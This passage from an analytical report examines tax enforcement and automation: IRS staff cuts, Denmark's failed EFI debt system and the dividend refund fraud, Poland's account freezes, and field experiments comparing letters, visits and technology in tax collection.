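Treasury officials countered that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The comparison is fairly demanding, because the same months a year earlier were mostly before the cuts. Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, also argues that technology now helps the agency choose its audits better.

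A few large cases could explain much of the rise. Bisignano told senators that the IRS had collected about $2 billion from its top five cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). If enforcement revenue had arrived evenly through fiscal 2025, five months of it would have been about $39 billion, and a 12% rise on that would be about $4.7 billion. The five cases might account for more than 40% of the increase, if the money came in during the five months of the rise and the previous year had no cases of that size. Large cases usually start years earlier, so they are weak evidence of what a smaller staff can find.

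The IRS reported record collections of $5.6 trillion for all of fiscal 2026, up nearly 5%, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Reports Record $5.6 Trillion in Collections and Faster Refunds* (2026). That total is probably before refunds, which grew by more than 20%. This would mean that collections after refunds rose more slowly. The late-October announcement gave no figure for enforcement revenue, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the 12% rise lasted.

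### An "AI-first" agency that is still hiring

In October 2026 Bisignano was promoting an "AI-first IRS" as a way to get more out of the existing workforce. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the agency had made more than 4,000 hires that year but that its headcount had hardly changed, so nearly as many people must have left or moved as joined.

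The plan follows a spring budget proposal to cut nearly 4,000 more jobs and use technology to make up for the lost staff. The agency conceded in the proposal that it couldn't maintain its performance with fewer people unless it modernised, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). Reuters puts the target at about 69,000 staff in fiscal 2027, down from a peak of 103,000.

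The 2026 filing season was an early indication of how far technology can replace the missing staff. It went fairly smoothly, according to FedScoop, but backlogs grew because of staff shortages and late delivery of new processing technology. Bisignano told Congress in March that he felt good about the number of employees he had. An internal memo obtained by NOTUS, a news site, shows that the IRS had sought and received special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly because shortages put the season at risk. The IRS also moved 1,173 employees from other units, more than half of them in senior grades, to jobs such as answering taxpayers' calls.

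The IRS struggled most with paper returns. Williamson and Chen (2026) report in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* that the average time to process one rose from 16 days to 30. The upheaval disrupted projects including an in-house scanning system that might have helped. In *It's hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was*, Rogelberg (2026) reports the argument of Douglas O'Donnell, a former acting commissioner, that the cuts at first set back the agency's long effort to automate. The IRS needs people to build and test new systems while others keep the old ones running, but by January 2026 its computer department had lost 42% of its staff to resignations and reassignments.

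### How to tell whether people are paying less

Random audits would give the best answer. The IRS could audit a sample of returns for 2025 and 2026 and compare the share of tax that people didn't report with the share in its 2014–2016 audits. That would take several years and a lot of the auditors' time.

Some signs should appear sooner, in data the IRS already holds. The agency can count the people who filed no return even though employers or clients reported paying them, and it can measure how much of the tax owed on filed returns is paid on time. But a recession could also increase late payment, so neither figure would be enough alone.

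Sole traders' returns would be more revealing. The IRS could compare the sales that traders report with their card takings, and check whether their costs are growing faster than their sales. If their reported profits fell behind while wages in the same industries kept rising, weaker deterrence would be a plausible cause.

Researchers could also compare states. Idaho, Maine, Iowa and Vermont lost the largest shares of their IRS staff, according to TIGTA. If self-employed people there began to report less income than similar people elsewhere, the economy would be a less likely explanation. But auditors can handle cases from other states by post. Taxpayers everywhere also heard about the cuts, and the comparison wouldn't detect a nationwide fall in honesty.

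## Why did Denmark's automated debt collection fail?

Automated letters helped the IRS keep collecting known debts while its staff shrank. A decade earlier, Denmark had tried to automate far more of its debt collection. Its tax authority, then called SKAT, already prepared most people's income tax returns by computer. In September 2013 it launched a system meant to collect unpaid debts with almost no manual work. Two years later the government decided to shut the system down after serious errors, including illegal collection, according to *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)* (2019), a report by Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office.

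### 490 kinds of debt

In 2005 Denmark made SKAT responsible for collecting 490 kinds of public debt, from unpaid taxes to police fines and parking tickets. The rules on interest and collection varied from one kind to another.

The government also merged the central and municipal tax administrations that year. It expected SKAT to provide the same service at lower cost, mainly by using new software. SKAT's budget shrank between 2011 and 2014, although the agency was struggling to deliver that software, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on the financial management of the Ministry of Taxation* (2015).

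The collection system, known by its Danish initials EFI, was the largest of six computer projects. By June 2014, the projects had cost about 1.5 billion kroner (200 million euros) in total, nearly three times the original plan, and were up to five years late. Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's system modernization project* (2015) found that SKAT had saved 190 staff-years instead of the expected 905. EFI was supposed to save 315.

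### How the errors built up

Suppose a driver doesn't pay a parking fine. The city sends the claim to SKAT, and an accounting program called DMI records the amount, the interest and the date after which nobody may collect the debt. EFI then selects and carries out a method of collection, such as a reminder or a deduction from wages. Neither program could collect anything without the other, but SKAT ran them as separate projects with separate suppliers. Nobody drew up a design for the whole system, according to Accenture's *Overlay Report* (2015), a consulting firm's analysis for the tax ministry.

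The first problem was the data. SKAT knew before the launch that errors in old claims, including wrong expiry dates, would carry over into EFI, as Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) explains. New claims could be wrong too. The software checked the format of dates but hardly checked whether they made sense. Public bodies could also change the amount or expiry date of a claim they had sent, without any check. The EFI team said it had no mandate to control what other bodies sent.

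DMI stored each debt's expiry date in at least two places, and the dates didn't always match. Suppose one expiry date for the parking fine was March 2014 and the other was March 2016. In 2015, SKAT might take money from a driver who no longer had to pay, or give up a debt it could still collect. The system also kept trying to collect expired debts that nobody had written off.

Nobody could test every combination of rules. If each of the 490 kinds of debt could involve any mix of ten complications, such as a bankruptcy or a death, there would be about 500,000 combinations. A team can test a sample of these if it knows the right answer in each case, but SKAT had no complete description of what the system was supposed to do.

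EFI's designers concentrated on what Accenture calls the "simple path", the most common route through the system, with correct data and no complications. The system had no proper way to handle insolvent debtors or seized property, and it gave officials no tools for managing individual cases. It could handle only very simple cases, so staff had to process the rest by hand or leave them.

The team ran only 53.8% of the tests originally planned. Nearly all of those passed, so many of the later errors were probably in untested parts of the system. The final rehearsal for moving old debts into EFI used 49% of the data instead of all of it, and major functions didn't work. The team still recommended going ahead in its report on the rehearsal.

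EFI had about 1,000 errors after the launch, and SKAT hadn't reduced the number much two years later. SKAT switched off most of the automation. If it had left everything on, debtors would have received far too many letters.

Accenture concluded that code quality was not a main cause of the failure. It recommended a new system, and may have had an interest in doing so because it sells such projects. But Rigsrevisionen had already found several of the same faults.

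### From repairs to closure

SKAT launched EFI in stages and knew that some functions would be missing at first. It hadn't planned how many people would have to do the work of those functions by hand, or for how long. In September 2014 it assigned 80% of its collection resources to repairs until the end of the year. SKAT had 1,200 staff-years for collection, so the repairs may have occupied the equivalent of 960 full-time staff during those months, three times as many as EFI was supposed to save.

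Legal safeguards were late as well. In 2005 Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman asked the ministry how the planned system would comply with administrative law, but received a description almost nine years later, when EFI was already partly in use, according to Ombudsmanden's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI* (2014).

By August 2015 the ministry had sorted the debts by how likely they were to be legally valid. It couldn't determine whether 7.5 million of the 20.5 million claims were valid, according to Skatteministeriet's *Redegørelse om Ét Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (2015). These doubtful claims had a face value of 34.3 billion kroner, nearly half the total. The ministry estimated that 81% of them were valid, so almost one in five automatic demands could have been illegal.

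Checking most of these claims by hand wasn't worthwhile. About 6.6 million were in the smallest group, which the ministry valued at an average of 316 kroner (42 euros) each, and an official's time could easily cost more than that. After closing EFI, SKAT collected only debts that staff or a software filter had found to be unexpired. It also had to add staff, and by May 2017 it had 1,027 people working on collection, according to a follow-up by Rigsrevisionen.

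Unpaid public debt rose from 72 billion kroner in June 2015 to 118 billion at the end of 2018. It had reached 164 billion by October 2026, according to the newspaper B.T.'s *Knap en halv million færre har gæld til det offentlige* (2026). EFI's failure doesn't explain all of the increase. The debt had already grown by 44% after inflation between 2006 and 2012, before EFI was launched. Interest also adds to it, generally at 6% a year, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Borgere over 50 år står for halvdelen af gælden til det offentlige* (2026). In June 2015 the ministry considered 52 of the 72 billion kroner uncollectable, including about 17 billion owed by people who couldn't keep up with the interest and new debts.

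### Refunds that nobody properly checked

While SKAT was struggling to collect debts, it also paid billions of kroner in refunds to people who weren't entitled to them. A clerk approved the refunds, but the work was so mechanical that a computer could have done it. A commission of inquiry later examined both the debt collection and the refunds, according to The Local's *Danish tax commission begins interviews in major investigation* (2019).

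When a Danish company paid a dividend of 100 kroner, it sent 27 kroner to SKAT as tax and the shareholder received 73. Some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, were exempt under tax treaties and could claim the 27 kroner back. To do so, they or their agents sent in a form, proof of their tax status at home, and a note from a bank or other custodian showing a dividend payment.

The scheme involved cum-ex deals, in which a buyer agrees to buy shares before the dividend date but receives them only afterwards. The buyer may get a payment that replaces the dividend, although the company has withheld no tax from it. The custodian's note could look just like one sent to a real shareholder.

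According to *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), the High Court's judgment in Denmark's lawsuit in England, one SKAT clerk, Sven Nielsen, processed well over 90% of the claims. He checked that the figures were consistent and the papers complete, then entered the claim for payment. He had only basic training from the 1980s, and it wasn't his job to find out whether the claimant owned the shares or whether anyone had withheld the tax. By 2015 he was processing 70 to 80 claims a day.

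| Year | Claims | Paid (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6,019 | 223 |
| 2011 | 7,129 | 310 |
| 2012 | 10,302 | 408 |
| 2013 | 12,765 | 1,476 |
| 2014 | 16,374 | 4,131 |
| 2015 | 11,644 (to August) | 6,350 (to June) |

Between 2010 and 2014 the number of claims nearly tripled, while the amount paid rose more than 18-fold. The state lost 12.7 billion kroner (1.7 billion euros) between 2012 and 2015, according to *Verdens måske dyreste advokat sikrer Danmark vigtig sejr i udbyttesag* (Christensen, 2026).

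SKAT had plenty of warning that traders could exploit its dividend tax refunds. In 2006 a French company claimed a refund of more than half the tax on a dividend from the Danish telephone company TDC, although another company owned 88% of TDC's shares. Officials discussed how traders might exploit the refunds, asked for more documents and eventually paid. SKAT later simplified the form and stopped requiring the Danish company to certify that it had withheld the tax. In February 2012 an official in the department wrote of the unjustified refunds, "I dare not quantify our losses".

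The tax ministry could also see refunds rising in the monthly accounts SKAT sent it. When outsiders reported the suspected fraud in 2015, SKAT was training new staff to process the growing number of claims, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on the Danish Central Tax and Customs Administration's management of refunds* (2016).

### Why Denmark lost its claim for deceit

Denmark sued in London over 4,170 refunds worth about 12.1 billion kroner. In October 2025 the judge, Andrew Baker, found that none of the refund claims was valid under Danish tax law and that some defendants, including the trader Sanjay Shah, had been dishonest. He still dismissed Denmark's contested claims.

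All of them required Denmark to prove that false statements had led SKAT to pay. SKAT argued that the papers amounted to statements that the claimant had owned the shares and received a dividend from which the company had withheld tax. The judge found that the papers mostly made no such statements. He also found that SKAT knew the papers didn't prove a right to a refund, and paid anyway. Even a letter openly describing the money as a substitute for a dividend would have made no difference. He therefore concluded that the alleged statements hadn't influenced SKAT's decision. He wasn't blaming SKAT for failing to spot a fraud, since such a failure is no defence in English law.

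The judgment also covers decisions made by machines. The judge accepted that if software rejects anyone who doesn't tick a box reading "I owned these shares", a false tick could count as deceiving the authority, even if no person reads the form. The same could be true of a clerk who checks the boxes without thinking. But SKAT called no witness who could explain why it had designed the refund process as it did, and the other evidence suggested that the process didn't depend on such statements. A tax authority that automates refunds would be better protected if it made claimants declare each fact that matters and recorded why it required each declaration.

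The Court of Appeal is due to hear Denmark's appeal in March 2027, according to B.T.'s *Danmarks erstatningssag mod Shah og co. berammet til foråret* (2026). A Danish court sentenced Shah to 12 years in prison in December 2024, but he maintains he used a legal loophole, and his own appeal began in November 2026, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026).

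### The replacement system

EFI's replacement, PSRM, is based on an American software package for tax authorities. PSRM's supplier, Netcompany, put the first part into use in May 2017. Development finished only 0.9% over its budget of about 1.29 billion kroner, according to a finance document from Denmark's parliament.

The new system checks each claim against a set of rules when it arrives, which addresses one of EFI's main weaknesses. Netcompany's *Helping Danish authorities recover billions of DKK in public debt* also reports that 95% of the tasks involved in demand letters, payment plans, wage deductions and offsetting debts against public payments need no case worker. This is the supplier's own figure, and it excludes work such as seizing property and investigating doubtful old debts.

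Netcompany says on its page that the system had collected more than 150 billion kroner by the end of 2023, but elsewhere on the page it gives the amount collected as 16 billion. The larger figure appears to be the total debt outstanding.

In 2019, Rigsrevisionen found that PSRM couldn't yet deduct debts from every type of income or fully support the seizure of assets, and that staff had to correct the effects of some errors by hand. The ministry hadn't tested the system at peak load. The ministry had also expected all of the roughly 800 public bodies that send in debts to be using PSRM by mid-2019, but only 47 were fully or partly set up in August. These findings concern missing functions and delays, so they can't be used to check Netcompany's later figure of 95%.

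Krog (2026) reports in *Helt vildt* that over five years, SKAT's successor agencies automatically offset debts of less than one krone against the tax refunds of 19,400 people, because the rules set no minimum.

Rigsrevisionen's *The Ministry of Taxation's efforts to prevent companies from going bankrupt* (November 2025) examined about 6,000 bankrupt companies whose debts the authorities could have kept from building up. It found shortcomings in how the authorities handled about 2,200 of them. Those companies ended up owing 1.9 billion kroner, only part of which would have been saved by better handling.

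Software had scored new companies for risk, but officials approved some risky ones without giving a reason. Another 228 companies had repeatedly failed to file returns, and officials didn't cancel the registrations of 46% of them within four to six months. About 4,400 companies owed enough for the debt agency to start collecting, but the agency took more than two months to begin in around 45% of cases. The old software may have contributed to these delays, since Netcompany expected new business debts to move to PSRM only between 2024 and 2027.

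The authorities are still dealing with EFI's errors. In June 2026 they announced that they would write off about 6.3 million small, faulty claims worth 775 million kroner, an average of 123 kroner each. That is about 70% of all the faulty claims, according to B.T.'s *Staten dropper at indkræve små gældsposter for 775 millioner* (2026). The state will also repay millions of kroner to people and firms that may have paid invalid debts, according to B.T.'s *Millioner skal tilbagebetales efter mangeårig usikkerhed om gæld* (2026).

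### What today's AI could fix

Many of EFI's faults were avoidable even in 2013. SKAT could have designed the two programs together, kept enough staff to do the work by hand, and delayed the launch after the failed rehearsal.

AI could now do much of the work that SKAT left out. It could read the laws on all 490 kinds of debt, write out the rules and point out where they conflict. It could then generate thousands of test cases, including bankruptcies, deaths and wrong dates. Officials would still have to decide what the system should do where the law is unclear.

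AI could also make small debts worth checking. An hour of an official's time costs too much to spend on a 316-kroner claim, but a language model could read the file for far less. But a model that judged 99% of the 20.5 million claims correctly would still get about 205,000 wrong, and the authority would need a way to correct those mistakes and repay people.

AI can't recover facts that nobody recorded. Suppose a traffic fine expires after three years unless the authority takes a formal step that restarts that period. If the file doesn't show whether the authority did this, AI can't determine whether the driver still owes the money, and someone has to choose between giving up the claim and risking illegal collection. AI also can't collect from debtors who have no money or assets.

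SKAT could have seen without AI that something was wrong with the dividend refunds. Simple addition would have shown that the refunds at issue in the English case came to 75% of all the tax on the brewer Carlsberg's 2015 dividend. Checking individual claims would have been harder, because SKAT would have had to demand records of the share trades, which AI could have helped to read. But SKAT's own officials had warned about the refunds for years, and managers could have ignored warnings from software just as easily unless it also stopped the payments.

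## Which enforcement can be automated, and which needs people on the spot?

Denmark's debt system failed partly because its records were wrong. With correct records, a tax authority can automatically put a lot of pressure on a debtor without any official leaving the office. If the baker owes 8,000 euros of VAT, the authority can keep the baker's income tax refund, order a bank to hand over money, or stop the bakery from issuing valid invoices. But these measures only work on people who have a refund, a bank account or a registration to lose, and most of the measures need someone outside the tax authority to carry out an instruction.

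### Penalties that work through records

| Penalty | Who has to carry it out | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a refund to pay a debt | The tax authority | People to whom the state owes nothing |
| Deduct the debt from wages | The employer | The self-employed and people paid in cash |
| Freeze or debit a bank account | The bank | People who hold cash or use someone else's account |
| Suspend a tax registration or the right to issue invoices | The authority's own system, and customers who want a tax credit | Unregistered traders and shops that sell to households |
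| Refuse or suspend a licence | The licensing office, and the police or inspectors who check licences | People who work or drive without one |
| Block travel | Border guards and airlines | People who stay at home or cross the border unseen |

Keeping a refund is the easiest of these because the authority already has the money. A wage deduction is less certain, since an employer willing to pay partly in cash can lower the official wage.

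Suspending a firm's right to issue invoices, like India's automatic blocks, puts pressure on the firm through its business customers. It would put much less pressure on a bakery that sells only to households.

Travel bans need people at the border to enforce them. In the United States, a 2015 law lets the IRS report people with large tax debts to the State Department, which can refuse or revoke their passports. The IRS needs no staff of its own at airports, but someone there still has to turn away travellers without a valid passport.

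### Freezing accounts in Poland and the United States

Poland looks for VAT fraud with a system called STIR, which analyses bank data. Every day, banks send it the account numbers, owners and transactions of their business customers, according to *When the State Freezes Your Money*, a guide by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec. Algorithms estimate which firms are likely to be involved in fraud. The tax administration can block a suspect's account for up to 72 hours and extend the block to three months. Biernacki notes that the administration only has to make its grounds for a block plausible, not prove them.

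The low standard of proof lets the authority act before the money disappears. Suppose a phone importer plans to send all its cash abroad tomorrow, including the VAT it owes. An audit would take months, but blocking the account keeps the money there while officials find out whether the importer is a fraudster.

Early figures suggest that officials used the power to block accounts sparingly. STIR rated 29,000 entities as elevated risks by late 2018 and 81,000 two years later, when it covered nearly 19 million accounts. But the head of the tax administration blocked only 41 accounts between May and December 2018, affecting at most about one in 700 of the 29,000 entities. The software therefore narrowed the search but rarely led to a blocked account.

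Caution makes sense because freezing an account can bankrupt a business that acted in good faith. A bakery that can't reach its money for three months can't pay its four employees or buy flour, even if the authority later finds nothing wrong. For this reason, Witczak and Valihura argue that officials should block accounts only in exceptional cases.

Polish courts have also stopped the authority from automatically adding a second penalty. VATupdate's *Blocked bank accounts alone not grounds for automatic VAT deregistration, court rules* (2025) reports that the authority can't strike a company off the VAT register just because it has blocked the company's accounts. It has to prove that the company took part in fraud-related activity. Courts in Łódź and Poznań had ruled similarly, but these rulings weren't yet final.

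According to VATupdate, STIR doesn't monitor private individuals' accounts, so a trader could avoid monitoring by asking customers to pay into a personal account. Poland partly closes this gap by requiring business customers to check a public list of VAT-registered firms' bank accounts before they pay. Businesses that don't check can face tax consequences, but households have no such duty.

The United States generally establishes a tax debt before it takes the money. Under sections 6331 and 6332 of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS normally has to demand payment and give 30 days' notice before it orders a bank to hand over a debtor's money. The bank then holds the money for 21 days, which gives the debtor a last chance to point out a mistake. A bank or employer that ignores such an order becomes liable for the amount, so the IRS rarely needs to send anyone to enforce it.

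A debtor can use those 30 days to empty the account. The Polish system prevents this but will sometimes freeze the money of people who owe nothing. Better software could reduce these mistakes, but the tax authority would still have to choose between acting before the facts are clear and giving a fraudster time to move the money. In either country, orders to banks and employers also stop working if too many of them disobey.

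### Where a computer has nothing to block

A market trader who buys and sells for cash may have no registration to suspend and no business account to freeze. Software can find some unregistered traders through card payments, online advertisements or their suppliers' invoices. If a trader leaves no such records, someone has to visit the market to find them.

Someone also has to confirm that a registered firm exists. When inspectors in Delhi visited the addresses of suspicious firms, they found many of the firms missing. A tax authority could ask for a video tour instead, but a fraudster can film a borrowed workshop or now use AI to make a convincing video of a fake one.

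Cargo inspection can be only partly automated. If a customs declaration lists 1,000 sacks of flour, software can compare the price, route and weight with earlier shipments, and a scanner can show whether the container is full. An officer may still have to open a sack to check that it contains flour. Paraguay's customs service uses models that reduce the number of containers officers have to open.

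When a debtor has goods but no money, the authority has to take the goods. A computer can mark a bakery's van as seized in the vehicle register, which makes it hard to sell, but someone has to find the van, tow it away and store it until the auction. The ovens and mixers aren't in any register, so an official has to go in and list them. If the baker locks the door or threatens the official, the police may have to come too. Arresting the organiser of a fake-invoice gang requires police from the start.

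### What a visit adds to a letter

Even when the authority already knows about a debt, a visit can bring in more than a letter. Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018), in *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, tested this with the IRS on employers who seemed to be falling behind with the tax they withhold from wages. Each quarter an IRS algorithm ranks such employers by risk, and officers contact the riskiest within 15 days. The experiment covered the 12,172 firms in the next-highest risk category, which the IRS wouldn't normally have visited.

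In early 2015 the researchers randomly divided these firms into three groups. One got no contact, another got a letter about the employer's duties and possible penalties, and the third got a visit from a revenue officer, who explained the same duties and asked some basic questions. Firms that still looked risky after a quarter got a second letter or visit.

The 2018 working paper reports that visits increased the tax that firms paid in the following quarter by 276%, and letters increased it by 34%. These percentages are easy to misread because they come from a logarithmic scale, on which a firm that goes from paying nothing to $1,000 counts for far more than one that goes from $50,000 to $100,000. A later version of the study gives the effects in dollars.

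| Over one year | Letter | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per firm | $4 | $220 |
| Extra tax from the firm itself | $322, not statistically clear | $10,233 |
| Extra tax from other clients of its tax preparer | No clear effect | $12,258 |

A tax preparer is an accountant or other adviser who fills in returns for clients. Each firm in the experiment shared a preparer with 23 other employers on average. After an officer visited a firm, those employers also began to pay more, probably because the preparer told them about the visit. In the later version, the increase took about three quarters to appear, which would fit preparers talking to most clients only occasionally. The working paper found a rise of 2% in the first quarter, so the timing is uncertain.

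The results for firms' subsidiaries are too unreliable to use. The working paper found that subsidiaries of visited firms paid less, while the later version found that they paid more.

Visits raised about 47 dollars for each dollar they cost, or 102 dollars counting the tax preparers' other clients. Letters raised about 80 dollars per dollar, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. An authority with officers to spare should therefore probably send them to more firms, while one without can still afford to send letters to everybody.

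The IRS already suspected that the firms in this experiment were behind. The officers mostly didn't uncover hidden income, and they told the firms little that a letter couldn't have. The visit may have worked because it showed that a particular person at the IRS was now following the case. If so, a telephone call from an AI agent might achieve less than a visit even if it gave the same information, though the experiment didn't test calls.

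Letters worked better in Indonesia, according to *Location Matters* (2025), which reports an experiment with the country's tax authority on 12,000 small businesses. Over a year, letters that warned of enforcement raised about 30 dollars for each dollar spent. Businesses near big-city tax offices already complied well without a letter, and the warnings raised compliance elsewhere to a similar level. A letter can make up for a distant office, at least for a year and as long as people believe the warning.

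Letters can also be more convincing when they mention a specific error. In *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, Almunia reports on letters to Ugandan firms whose VAT reports didn't match their trading partners'. Firms corrected only 23.8% of the discrepancies, but that was 14 times the rate without letters. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyer had received a letter, so buyers must have put pressure on them.

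World Bank economist Oyebola Okunogbe concluded from experiments with tax technology that identifying debtors and sending them notices won't keep payments up unless the government can credibly enforce the debt (World Bank, 2022).

### Collecting from door to door

Having people on the spot matters more where the tax authority has no list of taxpayers to write to. In 2016, the provincial government in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tried for the first time to collect property tax from most owners. For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel worked with the government to randomise the campaign across the city's 356 neighbourhoods, which had more than 27,000 properties.

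In some neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door. They registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house, asked for the tax and printed a receipt for anyone who paid. In the others, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves. Every fifth property in both groups received a flier about the tax.

Only 0.1% of owners paid where they received fliers but no visit, compared with 11.6% where collectors came to the door. Reported bribes didn't rise with the visits. But about 88% of owners still didn't pay where collectors came, so visits from people with little power to punish have limits too.

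The campaign also made people more politically active. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Many wanted better roads or protection from erosion before they would pay. A government that sends collectors to people's houses may have to listen to such demands.

In a later property tax campaign in Kananga, state agents collected the tax in some neighbourhoods and city chiefs, who are local leaders, collected it in others. The campaign covered 45,162 properties, according to J-PAL's *Delegating Property Tax Collection to Local Elites in the DRC*. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2022) found that the chiefs raised compliance by 3.2 percentage points and revenue by 44% compared with the agents, but also took more bribes.

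The chiefs seem to have done better because they knew which households were likely to pay and went to those first. They weren't more persuasive once they reached a house. In another group of neighbourhoods, state agents asked the chiefs which households were likely to pay before setting out, and the results supported the same explanation.

Technology can help collectors in a similar way. In Madina, a municipality in Ghana, properties are hard to find because many streets have no names or numbers. Researchers gave half the tax collectors there an electronic system for finding properties, while the other half kept using the manual system (IGC, *The promise and pitfall of technology*). The study covered 8,120 homes and businesses (J-PAL, *Improving local tax collection through technology in Ghana*).

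*Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) found that collectors with the new tablet system delivered 27% more bills. Revenue doubled, so each delivered bill brought in nearly 60% more. The paper attributes this to collectors spending more of their time on people who were likely to pay. The tablets saved them hours of searching, and they used those hours this way without being told to by the software. The collectors still had to deliver the bills and ask for the money.

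### Valuing buildings from satellite images

A property tax also requires a value for each building, and software can replace more of the official's work here. Knebelmann and colleagues tested this in 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar, the capital of Senegal, with about 41,600 properties. In half the neighbourhoods, officials estimated each property's rental value themselves. In the other half, they entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the state of the walls and the type of garage, and software combined these with satellite images to calculate the value.

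The researchers also calculated values for these properties without any of the officials' entries, using only the neighbourhood, the built area and the number of floors. To check the results, they hired licensed property assessors to value 2,289 of the properties.

The software that used the officials' entries had an average error 45% lower than that of the officials' estimates. The version without the entries had an average error 56% lower, because officials had recorded some features wrongly.

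Officials undervalued expensive houses most. For a house with a yearly rental value of 10 million francs, the tax code implies a bill of about 860,000 francs. At the average rates for the most expensive fifth of properties, the bill would be about 170,000 francs using the officials' valuations and about 660,000 using the software without their entries. Officials also valued the same photographed house 31% lower when told the owner was retired.

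Officials did better than the software on the cheapest properties, which they were less likely to overvalue, especially when they met the owner or when tenants could tell them the rent. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest letting officials value the cheapest fifth and software value the rest. An owner may also want a person to look at an unusual house. In 2020 Spain's Supreme Court allowed individual inspections to override values that the tax administration had calculated by formula.

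The process still needed people. The software was trained on 4,916 valuations by professional assessors, who had visited each building and counted its floors. Better satellite images could supply the number of floors, but officials also visited every property to find out who owned it. Even with correct valuations, the government still has to collect the tax, which only about 9% of owners in the study areas were paying before the programme.

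### Does removing officials reduce bribery?

The best argument for replacing tax officials with software, where software can do the job, is that some officials take bribes. In a 2013 World Bank survey, 32% of firms surveyed in Tajikistan expected to give gifts when they met tax officials. Small firms there filed returns in person every month, often with the same official.

Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied the effect of online filing on 1,498 small and medium-sized firms in the capital, Dushanbe. A randomly chosen group got training and help with registration, and 93% of them filed online, compared with about 60% of the rest. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect.

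Firms that switched saved almost five hours a month, or 40% of the time they spent on tax. On average, though, the switch had no clear effect on the tax they paid or on bribes.

The average combines two opposite changes. Among companies the tax authority had scored as high risk for evasion, electronic filing doubled tax payments. Okunogbe and Pouliquen think officials had been helping these firms pay less, which was harder to do once a firm had submitted its figures online.

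Companies with low scores paid fewer bribes after the switch to electronic filing, and their tax payments may have fallen by about 40%. Some owners said officials had forced them to overpay to meet revenue targets, so the fall may reflect less extortion. But officials may also have rejected returns showing no sales from shops they knew were busy, in which case electronic filing made evasion easier. The study can't show how much of the fall came from each cause.

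The evidence on bribes is less precise. To let firms answer without admitting anything, the researchers showed half of them a list of four legal ways of dealing with the tax authority and the other half the same list plus unofficial payments. Firms said only how many of the options they had used. Bribery fell by an estimated 59 percentage points among low-risk companies, far more than the 14% of firms that seemed to pay bribes in the comparison groups. The estimate is therefore evidence that bribery fell, but little evidence of how large the fall was.

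The gain in tax from risky companies didn't last. Within six months, 22% of the risky companies that got help had stopped filing online, compared with 9% of low-risk companies. In the second half of the year, the effect on risky companies' tax payments was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. If online filing is optional, the companies that benefit most from dealing with a friendly official will tend to do that instead. Tajikistan would probably have kept more of the gain by making online filing compulsory.

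Replacing officials can therefore reduce extortion and collusion, but it also loses what honest officials know about local businesses. More bribery does not always come with less revenue, since the chiefs in Kananga took more bribes and still collected more tax. Automation can also shift bribery to employees who can lift a bank freeze or delete a debt from the database, and they may be able to charge more than a clerk at a counter.

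### Who does each task

The table shows how work is usually divided in late 2026. "Assisted" means that software does part of the task and a person decides or acts.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send bills and reminders | Automated | The debt and the address are on record |
| Keep a refund to pay a debt | Automated | The authority already holds the money |
| Deduct a debt from wages | Mostly automated | The employer's payroll can make the deduction |
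| Suspend invoicing after missed returns | Automated in India | The portal can see that a return is missing |
| Freeze an account on suspicion of fraud | Assisted | A mistake can bankrupt an honest firm |
| Refuse a licence or block travel | Assisted | Someone has to check papers on the road or at the border |
| Value buildings | Assisted | Satellite images show size and location; people supply training data and handle unusual houses |
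| Find unregistered traders | Assisted | Cash traders may leave no records |
| Inspect cargo | Assisted | Software picks the container, but an officer opens it |
| Collect where few people have addresses or bank accounts | Assisted | Tablets help to find the house, but someone has to ask for the money |
| Confirm that a firm exists | Mostly people | Documents, photographs and videos can be false |
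| Seize goods | People | Someone has to enter, find the goods and take them away |
| Arrest suspects | People | It may require force, and police have the legal power to use it |

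## What happens to revenue when taxpayers or officials refuse to cooperate?

Bank orders, automatic bills and visits from officers work best when few people resist. A tax authority can seize property from one person who refuses to pay, but not from a million, and even one seizure requires officials who are willing to carry it out.

### Paying by choice under threat of punishment

The political scientist Margaret Levi calls paying tax by choice, while knowing that the state can punish refusal, quasi-voluntary compliance. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), she argues that people feel obliged to pay a government that keeps its promises, follows fair procedures and can punish those who don't pay. Punishment frightens would-be evaders and reassures willing payers that their neighbours are paying too.

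Trusting a government is different from accepting its right to rule. Levi expects people who do both to pay taxes without coercion, even if others might not. People who only trust the government will pay if they believe it will make everyone else pay, and people who do neither will pay only under coercion.

If a group seizes power illegally, this theory predicts that many people who used to pay willingly will pay only under threat. The state then needs more enforcement just when its own staff may be least willing to provide it. Revenue should fall least where taxpayers cannot refuse, or where a few armed people can control the place where they pay. The theory doesn't specify how much coercion is enough, so it doesn't rule out a sufficiently brutal government collecting as much as before.

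### Britain's poll tax

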